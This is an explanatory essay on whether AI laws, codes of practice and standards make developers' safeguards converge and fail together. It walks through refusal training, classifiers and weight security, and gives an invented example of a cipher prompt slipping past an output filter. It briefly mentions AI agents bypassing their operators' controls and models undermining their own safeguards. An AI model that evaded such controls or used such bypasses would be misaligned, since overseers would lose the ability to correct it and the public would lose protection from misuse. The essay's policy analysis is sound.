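# Safety standards, codes of practice and the convergence of AI safeguards

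## Reference frameworks, safeguards and what it means for safeguards to be the same

In AI safety, a safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI model, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or protecting its files from theft. Outsiders judge a developer's safety work against a reference framework, which may be a law, a technical standard, a code of practice or a risk management framework. Most reference frameworks are meant to set a common floor, which is a minimum level of protection that every covered developer must reach.

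The worry is that developers will all meet the minimum standard in the same way. If they install the same safeguard, one flaw in it weakens them all. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail through one shared flaw or event. A related term in computer security is monoculture, a population of machines that run identical software and so are vulnerable to the same attack. AI would have a compliance-driven monoculture if most developers used the same safeguard design because a reference framework made it the easiest to justify. Whether AI is heading there depends a good deal on what "the same" means, and people use the phrase in several quite different ways.

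### One developer's safeguards

One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means roughly that it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company therefore had to put extensive safeguards in place, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of them.

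The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is to remove hazardous text from a model's training data. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, its 2025 model that anyone can download. It filtered out harmful content, above all hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters from its older model GPT-4o. An experiment at Anthropic, a rival developer, gives some idea of the effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models from scratch on the rest. The filtering cut the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third, while preserving useful abilities.

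The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the finished model to turn down dangerous requests. It has to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusals. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra without any filters refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because attacker models had built the prompts to beat earlier GPT models.

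Filters outside the model then monitor the conversation, and Astra's filters have two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a message touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. Part of the first tier reads the generating model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text, and can flag problems before the text reaches the user.

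Staged access means different users get different limits. OpenAI lets security professionals it has vetted use a setting named Daybreak Blue. Astra completes 92% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under this setting, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards.

The last safeguard is securing the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Someone who stole a copy could run the model without the filters or account checks. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved checkpoints, restricts who can access them, limits what data can leave its networks and monitors for attempts to steal the weights.

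A stack like this helps most if its layers fail on different cases. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". It wants to lower failure correlation, the degree to which one safeguard's failure makes another's more likely. OpenAI is concerned there with layers inside one company, but failures may also be correlated between companies, for example if a prompt that defeats OpenAI's filter also defeats a competitor's.

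### Laws, standards, codes and voluntary frameworks

Four kinds of document could push competitors' safeguards together, and they differ in legal force.

A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. The European Union's AI Act is an example.

A technical standard is a specification from a standards body, and it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risk and reviews its own work. Auditors can certify organisations against it. Under EU law, a harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A developer that meets one gains a presumption of conformity, which means it is treated as meeting the law unless someone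 shows otherwise.

Signing a code of practice is voluntary but can have legal uses. Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its commitments mostly concern processes and results.

A voluntary framework has no legal force of its own. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. US agencies have since added similar guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation.

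A document's legal force is a poor guide to how much it shapes the design of safeguards. A voluntary checklist that names a particular measure can influence design more than a binding law that requires only a result, especially if large customers write the checklist into their contracts.

### Five levels of sameness

Two developers' safeguards can be the same at the level of the document, the process, the technique, the component or the assessor.

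- They share a document when they answer to the same text or fill in the same form. The AI Act requires a public summary of training content, and in Astra's OpenAI ticks the box for more than ten trillion tokens (word fragments) of text and describes that text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". A competitor could put the same words on the same form about an entirely different filter. Shared vocabulary belongs here too: NIST (2026) has put out a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, and of defences against them, to give later standards a common language.
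- They share a process when they take the same steps. The ten US practices include confirming that an incident is contained before agents go back to work, whatever tools do the containing. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also mentions work with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. That would give several companies one way to grade an attack, and no defence in common.
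- They share a technique when they use the same kind of safeguard. Anthropic, like OpenAI, runs classifiers over inputs and outputs and limits how much data can leave its systems. The resemblance may go further than that. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security software, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a probe that screens internal activations and hands suspicious conversations to a second classifier, which is very close to OpenAI's arrangement.
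- They share a component when the same model, dataset or product sits inside both safeguards. The GPT-4o filters that OpenAI used again for gpt-oss are a shared component, though within one company.
- They share an assessor when the same people test or certify them. Four private red-teaming organisations, whose staff attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, looked for jailbreaks in Astra before its release. Had they also tested a competitor's model, with the same methods, the two developers would have had an assessor in common.

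Safeguards that are the same at one level can differ at the next. Two developers' documents can match while their processes differ, because identical wording in the training-data form can cover different filtering work. Developers can also follow the same process but end up with different techniques. For example, if two developers each search for jailbreaks and find one, the first might retrain its model while the second adds a filter. Models can also share a technique without sharing a component, even when they come from the same developer. OpenAI has to train its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Finally, two buyers of the same product can hire different assessors.

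The implication fails in the other direction as well. Developers can have a component in common with no document, process or assessor behind it.

Shared components are the first concern for common-cause failure, because a flaw in a shared component is present in every safeguard that uses it. A shared technique is weaker grounds for concern, since two classifiers trained on different data may or may not have overlapping blind spots. A shared assessor contributes even less directly, because it can miss the same weakness in two places.

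### Two test cases

Two invented cases, built from realistic parts, show how much the distinction matters.

In the first case, one auditor examines developers A and B against the same standard, using the same set of dangerous biology questions. A has removed hazardous biology from its training data, so its model cannot give useful answers. B has kept that data and blocks harmful answers with an output classifier. Both pass. An attacker later discovers that asking for the answer in a simple cipher gets it past B's classifier. This doesn't work against A, because its model has no useful answer to give. However, A's model can still work with dangerous material it never learned if a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool fetches it. B's classifier has a fair chance of catching that. A and B are the same at the levels of document and assessor, but an attacker who defeats one learns little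 about how to defeat the other.

In the second case, developer C works under the AI Act and developer D under the law of a country with no equivalent. They follow different standards and hire different auditors. Both buy the same output filter from one vendor because it is cheaper than building their own. A cipher that gets past C's filter therefore also gets past D's without any adjustment.

Only C and D share a flaw. A and B may still share a gap in what they know about their own designs, because if the auditor asks every question in English, neither will learn of a weakness in other languages. This gap could hurt both only if both designs have that weakness. Even a shared flaw need not make both developers fail completely. If D has also trained its model to refuse requests in cipher, D has lost one layer of protection, while C may have lost all its protection.

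Measuring sameness by counting shared documents would rank the two pairs in the wrong order. The second pair also illustrates that a monoculture can grow without compliance, since price made the safeguards similar there. Similarity between developers' safeguards is therefore not enough to show that a framework caused it.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for worrying about compliance-driven monoculture runs as follows.

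1. Reference frameworks fix the design of safeguards, or favour one design over others.
2. Developers therefore converge: their safeguards become more alike.
3. Safeguards of similar design tend to fail together.
4. The added risk of joint failure can outweigh the gain from a higher floor.

A rule can state the result to reach (an outcome rule), the steps to follow (a process rule) or the measure to install (a design rule). Someone who denies premise 1 holds that frameworks contain almost no design rules. Because the premise uses the word "favour", they must also show that frameworks put only a light burden of justification on unusual designs. A framework may permit every design and still favour the reference measure by requiring extra proof from developers who depart from it.

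The "therefore" in premise 2 is a causal claim, which people can reject in two ways. They may think safeguards still differ despite the frameworks, or they may accept that safeguards are becoming more alike but attribute this to something else, such as common vendors, published research or engineers who change employers. People who take the second view should still worry about monoculture, but they have no reason to expect that rewriting the frameworks would fix it.

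Someone who denies premise 3 holds that convergence is mostly harmless, whatever causes it. The likely argument is that safeguards can look alike on paper but differ in their training data and underlying models, so that an attack on one does not carry over to another. Evidence from neighbouring fields only partly supports the worry about monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied whether decision systems with common components fail the same individuals, as when every employer's screening software rejects the same job applicant. Common training data reliably made such failures coincide more. Using the same base model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how each system adapted the model to its task. The study tested image and text classifiers rather than safeguards under attack, so its findings transfer only loosely, but they suggest that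 premise 3 will hold for some kinds of sameness and fail for others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the dangers of networks of AI agents.

Someone could accept everything before premise 4 and still want the common design. Suppose the reference filter is much better than what the weaker developers would have built themselves. Failures then become rarer overall, even though the remaining ones now happen together. An attacker who needs help from only one model would have gone to the weakest developer anyway, and the floor improves that developer's safeguards most. But premise 4 is only that joint risk *can* outweigh the gain. To refute it, a defender of common designs would have to show that this never happens under realistic conditions, which is hard to show. A claim this weak is easy to defend, but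 it leaves open how often the risk outweighs the gain and for which kinds of harm.

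## What the frameworks fix: outcomes, processes or designs

A framework can be open about one kind of safeguard and quite prescriptive about another, so any general claim about what AI rules fix needs checking clause by clause. The usual reply to the first premise is that the rules are about results and leave the engineering to developers. The European Parliament's research service described the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models in much this way, noting that companies "may use different technical means" to meet them (EPRS, 2025).

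The most detailed text to check this against is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025). It sets out ten commitments, each with numbered measures. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the whole EU market. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act currently presumes that a model has capabilities at this level if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

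### Safeguards against misuse

Measure 5.1 is the Code's only direct rule on these. Signatories must use safety mitigations that are "appropriate", and the mitigations must hold up well enough against attacks such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning, which is further training that can strip out a model's refusals. Samwald and colleagues then give eight examples:

- filtering the training data
- monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs
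- training the model to refuse some requests or answer them unhelpfully
- staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users
- giving other companies tools to reduce the risks
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
- infrastructure for AI agents, such as model identification and incident monitoring
- other emerging methods, such as defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards.

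The top four are more or less the stack that OpenAI built around Astra, but none of them is compulsory. Under the Code's glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum. Robustness under attack follows "including", so every signatory needs it. The eight mitigations are listed as "examples", so a developer could omit filters and refusal training altogether if something else kept the risk acceptable. The reply is therefore right that this clause sets no design rule.

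The outcome rule requires mitigations to keep systemic risk "acceptable", but under Measure 4.1 each signatory writes its own criteria for what that means. It must define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, leave a safety margin, and justify its choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Two developers could therefore set different limits for biological risk and both comply. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also left out key performance indicators, which could have given all signatories the same measures of success, in favour of tighter reporting commitments.

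Most of the detail is about process. Under Appendix 3, signatories must test whether their safeguards work under attack, using at least state-of-the-art techniques. They must draw out the model's abilities with as much skill as the misusers they are worried about would. Their evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already accepted as safe or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. For misuse, the chapter is therefore mainly a set of process rules, and "outcome-focused" doesn't quite describe it. It leaves design open because it regulates how developers look for weaknesses but has few rules on how they fix them.

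Even the process rules give providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that the results are hard to compare. GovAI recommends making the results more comparable, which would help the regulator and also make developers' processes more alike. The rules on outside evaluators could have a similar side effect, because stricter qualifications would mean fewer eligible evaluators, and developers would more often use the same one.

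### How "appropriate" points towards common practice

The Code favours some designs indirectly, through its definition of "appropriate". A measure can qualify by being best practice, state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means whatever providers of the models it covers accept as best, so a developer can defend an output filter partly by pointing to its competitors' output filters. State of the art means the forefront of research and technology. Under recital (a), signatories will often need to adopt at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

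Both yardsticks are the same for every developer. An unusual method that is neither widely accepted nor recognisably ahead of the field is harder to place on this scale, even if it works.

Recital (f) is meant to protect such developers. If they can show equal or better safety by more efficient alternative means, their innovation should count as advancing the state of the art. This leaves room for new designs, but two features matter for monoculture. The alternative has to be more efficient as well as at least equally safe, so a safeguard does not qualify if its only advantage is that it fails on different cases from everyone else's. The recital also describes successful alternatives as "meriting consideration for wider adoption". A good new design is therefore meant to spread, which makes sense if the aim is to raise the minimum level of safety, but it replaces one common design with another.

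The reporting rules are more even-handed. Under Measure 7.3, every signatory must describe all its safety mitigations, explain how they satisfy Measure 5.1 and state their limitations. Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep a record of why they chose a particular measure, whether it is best practice or more innovative. Formally, developers must therefore justify a conventional filter as fully as an unusual one, although they can cite more published evidence for the conventional one.

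### Protection of model weights

The rules on weight security are much more specific. Measure 6.1 requires a signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should withstand, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. This is the clearest outcome rule in the chapter. Unlike the rule on acceptable risk, it gives all signatories at least one common type of attacker to defend against.

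The design rules are in Appendix 4, which lists 25 objectives and pairs each with a measure. The measure for protecting stored weights, for example, is encryption with at least 256-bit security and keys held on a dedicated security chip. For weights in use, it is confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from other software on the machine. Other measures include multi-factor authentication, a registry of every device that holds a copy of the weights, limits on output rates, isolated environments for running models, and intrusion detection software on every device. Some of the 25 measures are activities rather than designs, such as staff training and background checks.

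Measure 6.2 requires signatories to use appropriate security mitigations, "including" those in Appendix 4, and the glossary's definition of "including" makes that list a minimum. Signatories can depart from a listed measure, for example because their infrastructure is different, if they use an alternative that achieves the same objective. Measure 7.3 requires a written justification for each departure. A developer that follows the list doesn't have to write one, but it must still show that its measures meet the Security Goal.

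How much freedom this leaves depends on the wording of the objective. "Reduction of the risk of model parameter exfiltration" (theft of the weights) is broad enough that many designs could achieve it. But another objective is independent external validation of security where in-house expertise is inadequate, and the measure listed for it is regular independent external reviews. Any alternative would still have to be a form of external review. Substitutes must also meet each objective on the list. A developer that kept its weights on a network with no outside connection might be very secure overall, yet it would still have to argue equivalence separately for each measure it left out.

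The reply that design is open is therefore only partly right for weight security. The Code permits other designs but clearly favours the listed ones, which is enough for the first premise. It mostly encourages signatories to use the same techniques rather than the same components, since they can buy or build their encryption wherever they like. Confidential computing may be an exception. Few manufacturers make AI chips that support it, so a rule that names the technique could in practice determine the component too.

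A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The commitment also ends when a developer publishes the model's own weights. Developers can phase in the security measures as their models become more capable.

### Safe harbours and reference models

Two other parts of the chapter make a familiar arrangement easier to defend, and neither is about filters or encryption.

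Measure 8.1 places an open duty on signatories to "clearly define responsibilities" for managing systemic risk, but it also recommends a structure. A company generally counts as having met the measure if it gives oversight to a board committee or independent body, makes the executives who run research or products responsible for the risks, has a separate executive monitor them, and assigns someone such as a head of internal audit to check that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for the same measure.

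This can make companies' management structures more alike, which is not the same as making their safeguards alike. It still shows how an open rule can come to favour one answer without prohibiting the others. Measure 5.1 contains no similar presumption. One that treated a two-tier classifier as sufficient, for instance, would make the first premise considerably stronger.

Appendix 2 lets a developer do less work on a model that resembles a "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that went on the market before the Code came out, or one that has been through the full risk assessment and whose report has reached the AI Office. In both cases the developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies for a given risk if three things hold:

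1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that add no material risk.
3. No known difference between the two models, in their safeguards or anything else, is likely to increase the risk materially.

The developer can skip the outside evaluation for any risk on which its model qualifies. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the developer can also skip the report update otherwise due every six months.

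This could discourage a developer from redesigning its safeguards, since it would have to assess any change as a difference. But it would probably affect mainly successive models from one company. To use a competitor's model as the reference, a developer would need "sufficient visibility" into characteristics such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code doesn't require access to the weights, and a developer can allow for missing information with a wider safety margin, but competitors tend to keep details such as architecture secret. The benchmark condition also excludes most new frontier models, because developers release them for their higher scores. Appendix 2 therefore gives little support to a claim that safeguards are similar across developers.

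### What the Code does in law

The Code is voluntary, so its influence depends on what developers gain by following it. Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties: evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not specify particular safeguards. Providers can show compliance in three ways.

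- **A harmonised standard.** Under Articles 40 and 55, meeting one gives a presumption of conformity, but only for the duties that the standard covers.
- **A code of practice under Article 56.** Providers can "rely on" an adequate code to demonstrate compliance. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the recital that explains this, and it reserves the word "presumption" for harmonised standards.
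- **Alternative adequate means.** Providers make their own case, and the Commission assesses it.

Samwald and colleagues distinguish the Code from a standard, and state that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In practice the gap may be narrower. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. For companies that adhere to the Code, enforcement will focus on whether they keep to it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

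No harmonised standard appears to compete with the Code yet. The Commission's 2023 request to the European standards bodies covered high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, but not general-purpose models. The think tank interface describes the Code as a bridge over this gap, because formal standards can take years to write. A future standard could matter more for monoculture than the Code does, because if it named particular safeguards, a developer that installed them would be presumed to comply with the law. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the changes mainly delayed the deadlines for high-risk systems and left the core requirements unchanged.

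Companies that don't sign the Code must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A developer that declines to sign may therefore still end up describing its safeguards by how they differ from the Code. The comparison is loose for misuse safeguards, because the Code specifies so little of their design, but for weight security it could mean going through 25 listed measures.

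The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not listed. Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that aims for a "coherent application" of the Code. There they can agree on how to interpret the open clauses.

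The Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their safety practices after recent incidents.

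Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, says the Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is his paraphrase, and it goes further than the Act, which requires non-signatories to satisfy its articles, not the Code's chapters. If the Office shares his reading, the alternative route is narrower than the Act's text suggests. It is too early to tell, because the public record so far contains only questions and no ruling on whether an unusual safeguard was adequate.

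### California, New York, NIST and ISO

The American laws contain even less about design. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, apply mitigations and secure unreleased weights. They must also follow that framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. But the law doesn't require any specific mitigation or set a maximum level of risk. A developer violates it mainly by failing to publish a framework, not following the one it published, or making misleading statements.

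One provision of SB 53 mildly encourages common practice. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice. Like the Code's definition of "appropriate", this makes other companies' choices a natural point of comparison, though it doesn't oblige anyone to copy them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators first passed a version that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was an outcome rule, though a vague one. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. It now centres on a published framework, and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's. A developer can probably satisfy much of both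 laws, and part of the EU Code, with one well-written document, so these laws mostly encourage similarity in developers' documents.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is written for organisations of every kind. It lists outcomes, such as having evaluated and documented a system's security and resilience, but leaves each organisation to decide how secure the system should be. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI is more concrete. It suggests but does not require around 200 actions, many of them about testing.

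ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer in form to the Code's treatment of weight security. An annex lists 38 reference controls, and an organisation seeking certification must explain why it has included or left out each one. But the controls concern matters such as policies, impact assessments, data quality and record-keeping, so two certified developers could still have completely different defences against jailbreaks.

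The table sorts the main rules by type.

| Framework | Safeguard | Outcome rules | Process rules | Design rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Misuse | Risk acceptable by the developer's own criteria; robust under attack | Model evaluations, attack tests, outside evaluators, reports | None; eight examples |
| EU Code | Weight security | Withstand the attackers in the Security Goal | Security reviews, red-teaming, reports | Most of the 25 listed measures, unless an equivalent replaces them |
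| SB 53 | Misuse | None | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | None |
| SB 53 | Weight security | None | Describe and follow own security practices | None |
| RAISE Act | Misuse | None in the amended law | Much as in SB 53 | None |
| RAISE Act | Weight security | None in the amended law | Much as in SB 53 | None |
| NIST framework | Misuse | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Govern, map, measure and manage risks | None |
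| NIST framework | Weight security | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Evaluate and document security | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Misuse | The organisation's own objectives | Risk and impact assessments, internal audit | None specific to misuse; 38 mainly managerial controls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Weight security | The organisation's own objectives | Same management system | None specific to weights |

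The only substantial set of design rules is in the weight-security half of the EU Code. The texts contain no instruction to use the same refusal training or the same filters. To argue that the frameworks still push developers that way, one would have to show that the softer references to best practice and the state of the art have that effect, or that regulators read the open clauses more narrowly than the drafters wrote them.

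Even for weight security, the Code may change less than the texts suggest. A large technology company would already have many of the listed measures, such as multi-factor authentication, phishing filters and regular software updates. The Code is more likely to affect design where a measure is expensive and not yet routine. Confidential computing is probably the best example, but the drafters qualified that measure with "as appropriate".

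## Why developers choose the reference design when the rule leaves a choice

Outside weight security, a developer can usually comply by using a safeguard of its own design. According to the second premise, most developers will choose the reference design anyway. Some of the pressures that could lead them to do so come from the wording of the rules, while others would exist without any rules. Only pressures from the rules would make a monoculture compliance-driven.

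### The burden of justification

A regulator has to decide whether a developer's safeguard is adequate. If the safeguard is an output filter, the developer can cite published tests of similar filters, and the officials have probably seen several already. If the safeguard is unusual, the developer may have to devise tests, pay outsiders to run them and explain results that officials can't compare with anything, all of which may delay the launch. The developer bears these costs, so it will build the unusual safeguard only if its own benefit exceeds them.

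Companies that don't follow the EU Code already face a version of this burden, since the European Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information. The Commission's reason, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), is that the AI Office "will have less of an understanding" of how they comply. The requests can come at any point in a model's life and cover later modifications, so the burden can recur. The same reason could apply to a signatory with an unusual filter, even though it follows the Code, because the AI Office would be unfamiliar with the filter.

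Vague rules can make the familiar answer more attractive, as *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues about the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules describe outcomes so abstractly that providers may in practice need certification or harmonised standards to be sure of meeting them, even where the law lets them check their own compliance.

The burden of justifying an alternative can block a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose every developer in a market uses the same output filter, and Developer E thinks of one that costs the same to build but fails on different cases. The new filter would cut E's own expected losses by €1 million, but justifying it would cost €2 million, so E would lose money by adopting it. Yet it would also spare other people €5 million. If a flaw disabled the common filter, E's model would still be protected, so fewer attacks would succeed at once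 and other developers' customers could switch to a working model.

| € million | Developer E | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower expected losses | +1 | +5 | +6 |
| Cost of justification | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Net effect | −1 | +5 | +4 |

E would be €1 million worse off, so it uses the common filter, and society forgoes a net gain of €4 million. E would make the same choice however rich it was, because it would still be paying €2 million to save €1 million.

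The €5 million is the least certain figure. If attackers need help from only one model, they can go to any of E's competitors, and the benefit to others could be close to zero. The benefit also shrinks if most competitors copy E, because E's design then becomes the common one.

The burden has some value, because the proof may reveal that an alternative doesn't work. Suppose three other developers also propose alternatives, but theirs are flawed and would each do €3 million of net harm. If the regulator let all four go ahead without proof, E's design would gain €6 million and the others would lose €9 million. Demanding proof would be better, even at a price that deters E. If the proof cost only €500,000, E would go ahead and the flawed designs would fail, for a net gain of €5.5 million minus whatever the other three developers spent on testing. The demand for proof is therefore reasonable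 in this example, and the harm comes from its high price.

### "State of the art" clauses

A company has to work out what the Code's "state of the art" requires largely from what the leading developers do. Once one of them publishes a safeguard and reports good results, regulators and evaluators know it is feasible. Competitors then have to match it or explain why they haven't, and the easiest way to match it is often to use the same technique.

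METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how leading developers' practice can turn into a benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the draft as a sample of the document that the Code requires. The August 2025 version includes a risk tier for models that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. To make the tier measurable, METR pointed to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had each decided as a precaution that their model might have reached a similar threshold. METR presumed that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks belongs in the tier.

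The sample safeguards for that tier also follow published work. They include filtered training data, identity checks for users who want advanced capabilities, monitoring, refusal training, and input and output filters. METR cites Anthropic's research on classifiers both for the filters and for a requirement that thousands of hours of red-teaming fail to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any dangerous question.

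METR tells developers they can make other commitments, but it also put its sample text in the public domain and offers it as an editable file. A company that is short of time can keep the sample safeguards and use that design where the Code leaves the choice open.

The Code gives developers a reason to improve on the usual filter. But its drafters also want successful new methods to spread, so safeguards could improve over time without varying more from one developer to the next.

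Developers also influence the rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank report that compares nine frameworks for advanced AI, finds that the toughest American bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic similarly says that SB 53 made mandatory the kind of transparency that it and other developers had already adopted. Some of the similarity between developers therefore predates the rules. A law can still preserve that similarity by requiring companies to keep common practices they would otherwise have dropped.

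### Legal protection for following custom

Suppose someone uses a model to cause serious harm and the victims sue the developer for negligence. In common-law countries such as the United States, the court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care, and usual industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable. A developer that used the customary filter can point to competitors that use it too, but one that used its own design has to defend its judgement to people who already know that the design failed. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer the customary filter even if the engineers think the alternative is slightly safer.

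Following custom is not a complete defence against liability. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Carrying a radio was not yet the general custom, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Under that principle, developers have a reason to go beyond common practice when a better safeguard exists, but much less reason to install a different one that is about as good.

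SB 53 creates another incentive to choose conventional safeguards. Kodama and Chen note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own published framework. A developer might therefore hesitate to promise an experimental safeguard it may later want to withdraw. But it can use the safeguard without promising it, so the fines probably affect the published frameworks more than the safeguards developers use.

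The EU gives more explicit protection in a separate code on marking AI-generated content, for example with hidden watermarks. The Commission published it on 31 July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide as EU transparency rules take effect* (2026), a company that signs and follows this code is presumed to meet the matching duties in the AI Act. The article reports 82 signatories to the part for providers. Meta is one of them, although it declined to sign the Code for general-purpose models.

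### Shared tests, tools and assessors

Testing an advanced model is expensive, and recital (e) of the general-purpose Code encourages signatories to save effort by sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Developers already share some assessors. CSIS reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test their models before release. Anthropic has also worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and METR.

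If several developers face the same test, they will learn what it measures and adjust their safeguards until they pass. Evaluators will tend to refine the test for the designs they see most often. For instance, METR's sample requirement about universal jailbreaks suits a model trained on dangerous biology with filters around it. If a developer has instead removed the biology from the training data, a more useful test is whether someone could restore the knowledge through further training or by pasting in documents. An evaluator without such a test would have to build one first, which adds to the work the developer must do to justify its design.

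But tests need not favour one design. If skilled attackers can try to get dangerous answers by any means they like, the test favours neither a developer that filters outputs nor one that filters training data. An assessor who examines several companies' safeguards is also well placed to notice a weakness they all share. The pressure towards similar designs comes mainly from fixed tests, so it should be weaker where evaluators have the time and access to improvise.

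Some tools are meant to be shared. The AI Act requires marks on AI-generated content to be "interoperable" as far as is technically feasible, since a website can't practically run a different detector for every model. Anthropic attaches information about origin to image files in an open format called C2PA. The Next Web reports that OpenAI joined the coalition behind C2PA in May 2026 and arranged to put Google's SynthID watermark in its images, so two competitors share that component. OpenAI made this arrangement after the AI Act became law but before the Commission published the marking code, so the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI did it to comply.

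### Imitation under uncertainty

Companies also copy each other when no rule or test gives them a reason to. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become similar partly because those with unclear goals or poorly understood technology tend to model themselves on others they consider successful or legitimate. They treated state pressure and shared professional training as separate causes.

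AI safety fits that description, because nobody can confidently measure how far a safeguard reduces the chance of a rare disaster. The spread of company safety policies is a plausible example of imitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that METR introduced the concept in 2023, that the first policy appeared that September, and that twelve developers went on to publish one. Anthropic published the first, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. But at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies also signed safety commitments that included publishing such a policy, so imitation isn't the only explanation.

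Policies are also easier to copy than safeguards, because anyone can read a competitor's policy, but the training data and settings of its filters are mostly secret. So imitation should make developers' documents and general techniques more alike than the details of their filters.

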